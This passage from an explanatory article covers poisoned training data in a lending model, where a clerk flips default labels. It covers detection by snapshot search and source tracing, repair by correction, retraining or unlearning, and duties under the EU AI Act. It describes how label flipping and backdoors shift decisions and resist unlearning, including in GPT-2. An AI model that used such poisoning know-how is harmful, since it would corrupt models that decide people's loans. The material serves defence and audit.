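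A policy change can have the same effect on predicted risk as the clerk's attack. If 101 of the group's 200 defaults were restructured loans and the servicing firm began to count such loans as "repaid", the predicted risk would also fall to 9.9%. But every clerk would then label restructured loans this way, in every group.

Some changes fall between two rows. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which can change the image format even though the patients are the same. A change can also have more than one cause. If correcting the false labels raised the group's predicted risk from 9.9% to only 17%, the labels would explain about seven points of the fall, and the lender would still have to explain the other three.

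### Why the data rarely shows intent

The clerk's ten corrections from September all concerned newly self-employed borrowers, who account for 4% of defaults. If the clerk had picked ten defaults at random, the probability that all ten would come from this group is 0.04¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. That rules out random errors, but not an honest mistake that affects the whole group, such as a faulty list of late payments.

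A pattern helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other. A clerk who wanted to get the group accepted and a clerk who worked through a faulty list would both produce ten corrections out of ten, so the pattern doesn't change the odds of fraud versus error. Finding the faulty list would change those odds, as would evidence of a payment to the clerk or a second round of false corrections after a warning. Until it knows more, the lender should check every further correction from that clerk.

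### Finding the first bad month

Suppose the lender has kept 16 monthly snapshots of its training data, each with all the records up to that month. A model trained on snapshot 16 shows the shift, and the last model from before snapshot 1 did not. If a single bad batch caused the shift, the first bad snapshot could be any of the 16, and each retraining halves the number of candidates.

| Retraining | Snapshot used | Group's predicted risk | Snapshots that could be the first bad one |
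|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20% | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.9% | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 20% | 11 or 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 9.9% | 11 |

For n candidates the search takes log₂ n retrainings, rounded up, so 1,000 daily snapshots would need ten. The lender should use the same code and settings each time. It could instead score the same applications with the 16 versions it released, which requires no retraining, but then a change in the training code could look like a change in the data. The search also relies on the bad records staying in every later snapshot. If the lender drops old records, a bad batch may disappear from later snapshots, and halving the range can lead to the wrong month.

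When an attack shifts the model gradually, the first snapshot that looks bad may come months after the attack began. If the clerk flips ten labels a month from the first month on, the group's predicted risk is 19% after one month, 15% after five and 9% after eleven. A lender that counts a snapshot as bad when the risk is below 10% will pick month 11, and one that draws the line at 15% will pick month 6. The one-point drop in month 1 is smaller than ordinary chance variation in a group of 1,000 records. The lender should therefore retrain the model on each of the 16 snapshots and plot the results. It should also list the labels that changed between neighbouring snapshots, because ten changes a month in one direction and one group are much easier to see there.

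### Finding the source and the records

Comparing snapshot 11 with snapshot 10 narrows the search to one month's additions. Suppose these include 2,000 new outcomes and 141 corrections, instead of the usual 40. The lender retrains on snapshot 11, leaving out one source at a time. It can't leave out the whole servicing firm, because the firm supplies all the outcomes and no labels would remain, so it undoes each clerk's corrections separately. If the predicted risk returns to 20% when the lender undoes clerk 17's 101 corrections, and hardly moves when it undoes anyone else's, the lender has found the source.

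A large source can look poisoned merely because it is large. Leaving out a broker that supplied 400 of the group's 1,000 records will usually move the estimate even if every record is correct. The lender should compare that change with the changes it gets from leaving out 400 of the group's records at random, repeated several times.

The test can also miss sources that act together. If three clerks had each flipped 60 labels, the predicted risk would be 2%. Undoing one clerk's flips would raise it to 8%, and the model would still accept the group. The lender therefore has to check the predicted risk as well as the decision, and test combinations of sources that moved the predicted risk in the same direction.

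Influence estimates can then rank the records by how much each one contributed to the disputed decision. In a model with a single estimate for the newly self-employed, a record falsely labelled "repaid" has the same influence as a correctly labelled one. The ranking would therefore put all 901 of the group's "repaid" records at the top, and about one in nine of them would be false. This is still useful, because the lender would have to compare only 901 records with bank statements instead of 100,000.

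*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two tools that start from one wrong decision. Poison Forensics repeatedly clusters and prunes the training records to isolate those behind the error, and GAS ranks records by a rescaled estimate of their influence. Both did less well on unbalanced training data, so they may also do less well on the lender's records, only 5% of which are defaults.

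Tracing is harder in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. The method proposed in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* relies on saved copies of the shared model and of each participant's updates from chosen rounds of training. An operator that joins such a project should agree in advance who keeps these copies. *UTrace* (2024) also addresses how to trace poisoning in collaborative training.

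### Removing false records or correcting them

The most dependable repair is to return to the last clean snapshot and retrain. In the example this is snapshot 10, so the lender would temporarily lose six months of data, or about 12,000 new outcomes. The lender can add these outcomes back as it verifies them, starting with those from the affected group.

Deleting only the false records keeps more data but works badly against flipped labels. Each flipped record belongs to a borrower who really defaulted, so deleting it removes a default from the group's history. The table compares the repairs for the attack with 101 flips and for a slightly larger one. The group's correct predicted risk is 20%, and the lender's limit is 10%.

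| Repair before retraining | Predicted risk, 101 flips | Predicted risk, 120 flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Delete all the false records | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Correct four fifths of the false labels | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| Correct all the false labels | 20.0% | 20.0% |

With 120 flipped labels, the lender could find and delete every false record, retrain the model, and still wrongly accept the group. Deleting fabricated records, however, is correct because they describe no real borrower.

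Missing some of the bad records matters more when the attack is a backdoor. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated. Even when the operator identified 80% of the manipulated records and retrained without them, the harm remained. The new model learns the same exception from the missed records, and few clean records contradict it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore points out that plain retraining is no longer the standard for judging other repairs when some bad records remain unknown.

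### What machine unlearning can remove

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data, without full retraining. The lender does not need it, because refitting a regression on 100,000 records takes little computation. The exam board might need it if the poison were in the general language model on which its judge is built.

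Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned the training data of an image classifier and of GPT-2, a small language model used to classify film reviews. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. In one experiment, the attack lowered the image classifier's general accuracy. The table shows its accuracy on clean test images after several of the repairs.

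| Repair | 750 of 50,000 images poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model against a "teacher" copy | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training steps on the poisoned records | 10% | 10% |
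| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training on clean data worked almost as well as full retraining here, while gradient ascent left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. Which method worked better depended on the attack, and none removed every kind of poison. Further training typically failed against attacks on chosen images. Gradient ascent helped against such attacks in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

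The study also exposed a weakness in how auditors check unlearning. Auditors usually test whether a model's errors reveal that a record was in its training data, and most of the methods passed this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to some training records and kept a copy of the noise. A model trained on those records is slightly correlated with the stored noise, and successful unlearning should remove that correlation. Some correlation remained after every method they applied to the image classifier.

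The paper offers two explanations for these failures. Poisoned records moved the parameters further than the same number of ordinary records did, so a small computing budget may not be enough to move them back. The shift was also nearly perpendicular to the direction in which further training on clean data moves the model. Both explanations were tested only on linear and logistic regressions, so they are less certain than the failures themselves.

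Other studies, some older and some newer, report what such methods can do in narrower settings:

- **Partial knowledge of the poison.** A method called selective synaptic dampening weakens the parameters that matter most to the bad records. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an earlier study, it removed a simple BadNets backdoor when the operator knew only 10% of the manipulated records. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.
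- **No training data.** Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, needed only a small set of examples with the same type of corruption. Their method works on differences between models' parameters. They report that it nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to false labels.
- **A safeguard against damage.** *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarise text. It checks quality on 500 clean documents every ten steps and restores the previous copy if quality falls below 95% of the original. Removing about 1,000 detected records took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

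None of this overturns the 2024 finding. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that includes flipped labels, found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the operator knew all the poisoned records. One method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", repeats that existing methods often fail against poisoning, but it cites Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments and adds no new test.

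Attackers can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can choose training records that take much longer to remove with certain unlearning methods that have mathematical guarantees. Operators who use unlearning should therefore keep enough time and computing capacity for full retraining. They should also run every pre-release test on the repaired model and try to reproduce the behaviour that first raised concern.

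### Decisions already made

Repairing the model does not correct the decisions it has already made. To find the people affected, the lender rescores every application since the first bad version, using the inputs in its decision log. The model used for rescoring should be trained on the same data snapshot as the bad version, with only the false labels corrected. A model trained on newer data would change other decisions too, and the lender could not tell which changes the poisoning had caused. If the bad version had been in use for a year and had accepted all 100 newly self-employed applicants each month, rescoring would identify 1,200 people whom the lender should have refused.

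These borrowers did nothing wrong, and their contracts normally remain valid. If any fall behind, the lender can contact them early and offer easier terms. The borrowers' repayments and defaults are real outcomes, so they belong in the training data, with a note of which model version approved each loan.

Wrong refusals need more work because the applicants have left. If false "defaulted" labels made the lender refuse a reliable group, it should reopen those cases itself rather than wait for appeals, since few applicants will suspect that the training data was at fault. A loan officer can decide on the original information and let applicants add anything newer that helps, so that those whose finances have worsened since the refusal don't lose out because of the delay. If the corrected score is so close to the limit that ordinary retraining could move it across, the lender should decide in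 the applicant's favour or have a person review the whole file.

If the lender corrects the false records only in its own copy, the servicing firm's next file may bring the errors back, so the firm has to correct its database too. The lender must also check its test sets, its reference set and every table it calculated from the false outcomes. It should keep the poisoned snapshot as evidence and build a corrected one beside it. Applicants whom it wrongly refused have no repayment history, so the lender should not record them as defaults. The exam board must not use a faulty judge's grades to train the next judge.

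A notice to the people affected should explain what went wrong, which decision it influenced, what the new decision is and how to challenge it. It need not name or accuse the clerk. The lender should also tell anyone who received the wrong decisions or the affected data, such as a credit bureau or a partner that trains its own models.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed part of that duty. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, employment and education, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

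| Article | Main duty | Date for a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Govern training and test data, including its origin, labelling, errors and possible bias | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 15 | Take measures against poisoning and harmful feedback loops | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Monitor the system in use under a written plan | 2 August 2026 |
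| 73 | Report serious incidents and investigate them | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment did not move the last two dates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also gives August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so Articles 72 and 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

Article 15 is the only one of the five that mentions data poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must "where appropriate" take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. The general sentence before this requirement refers to "unauthorised third parties", which fits an intruder better than a clerk whose job is to enter outcomes. The sentence on poisoning has no such limit, so a careful provider will cover both intruders and authorised staff. For systems that continue to learn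 in use, Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It does not specify whether a model retrained monthly counts as one that continues to learn.

Article 10 requires data to be as free of errors as possible, but prescribes no method for finding false labels. The amendment moved Article 10's rule on sensitive personal data to a new Article 4a. Under this rule, a provider may exceptionally use data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. This exception could help a lender find out whether poisoning had harmed a protected group. Article 12 covers events in the running system and does not mention label histories or training snapshots, so logs that satisfy it may lack the detail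 needed to trace a false record.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives shorter limits of ten days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities, which is another reason to preserve the faulty version and experiment on copies.

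Poisoning counts as a serious incident under the Act only if it has consequences such as death, serious harm to health or property, or breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A poisoned lending model that approved too many newly self-employed people would probably not qualify, but one that learned from false labels to refuse women might. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold as vague. The European Commission's guidance was due in August 2025, and a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), followed that September. It describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Article 73 requires providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law to report only breaches of fundamental rights for their Annex III systems.

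The Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment does not settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

Technical standards have to supply most of the detail. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't specify how many false records a model must withstand, how to test for a poisoned group, or how far a criterion may move between versions. The European Union cites the late arrival of standards as a main reason for the postponement. It also dropped the plan for a binding monitoring template under Article 72, and the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. Until then,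 providers have to choose their own tests and limits and be able to justify them.
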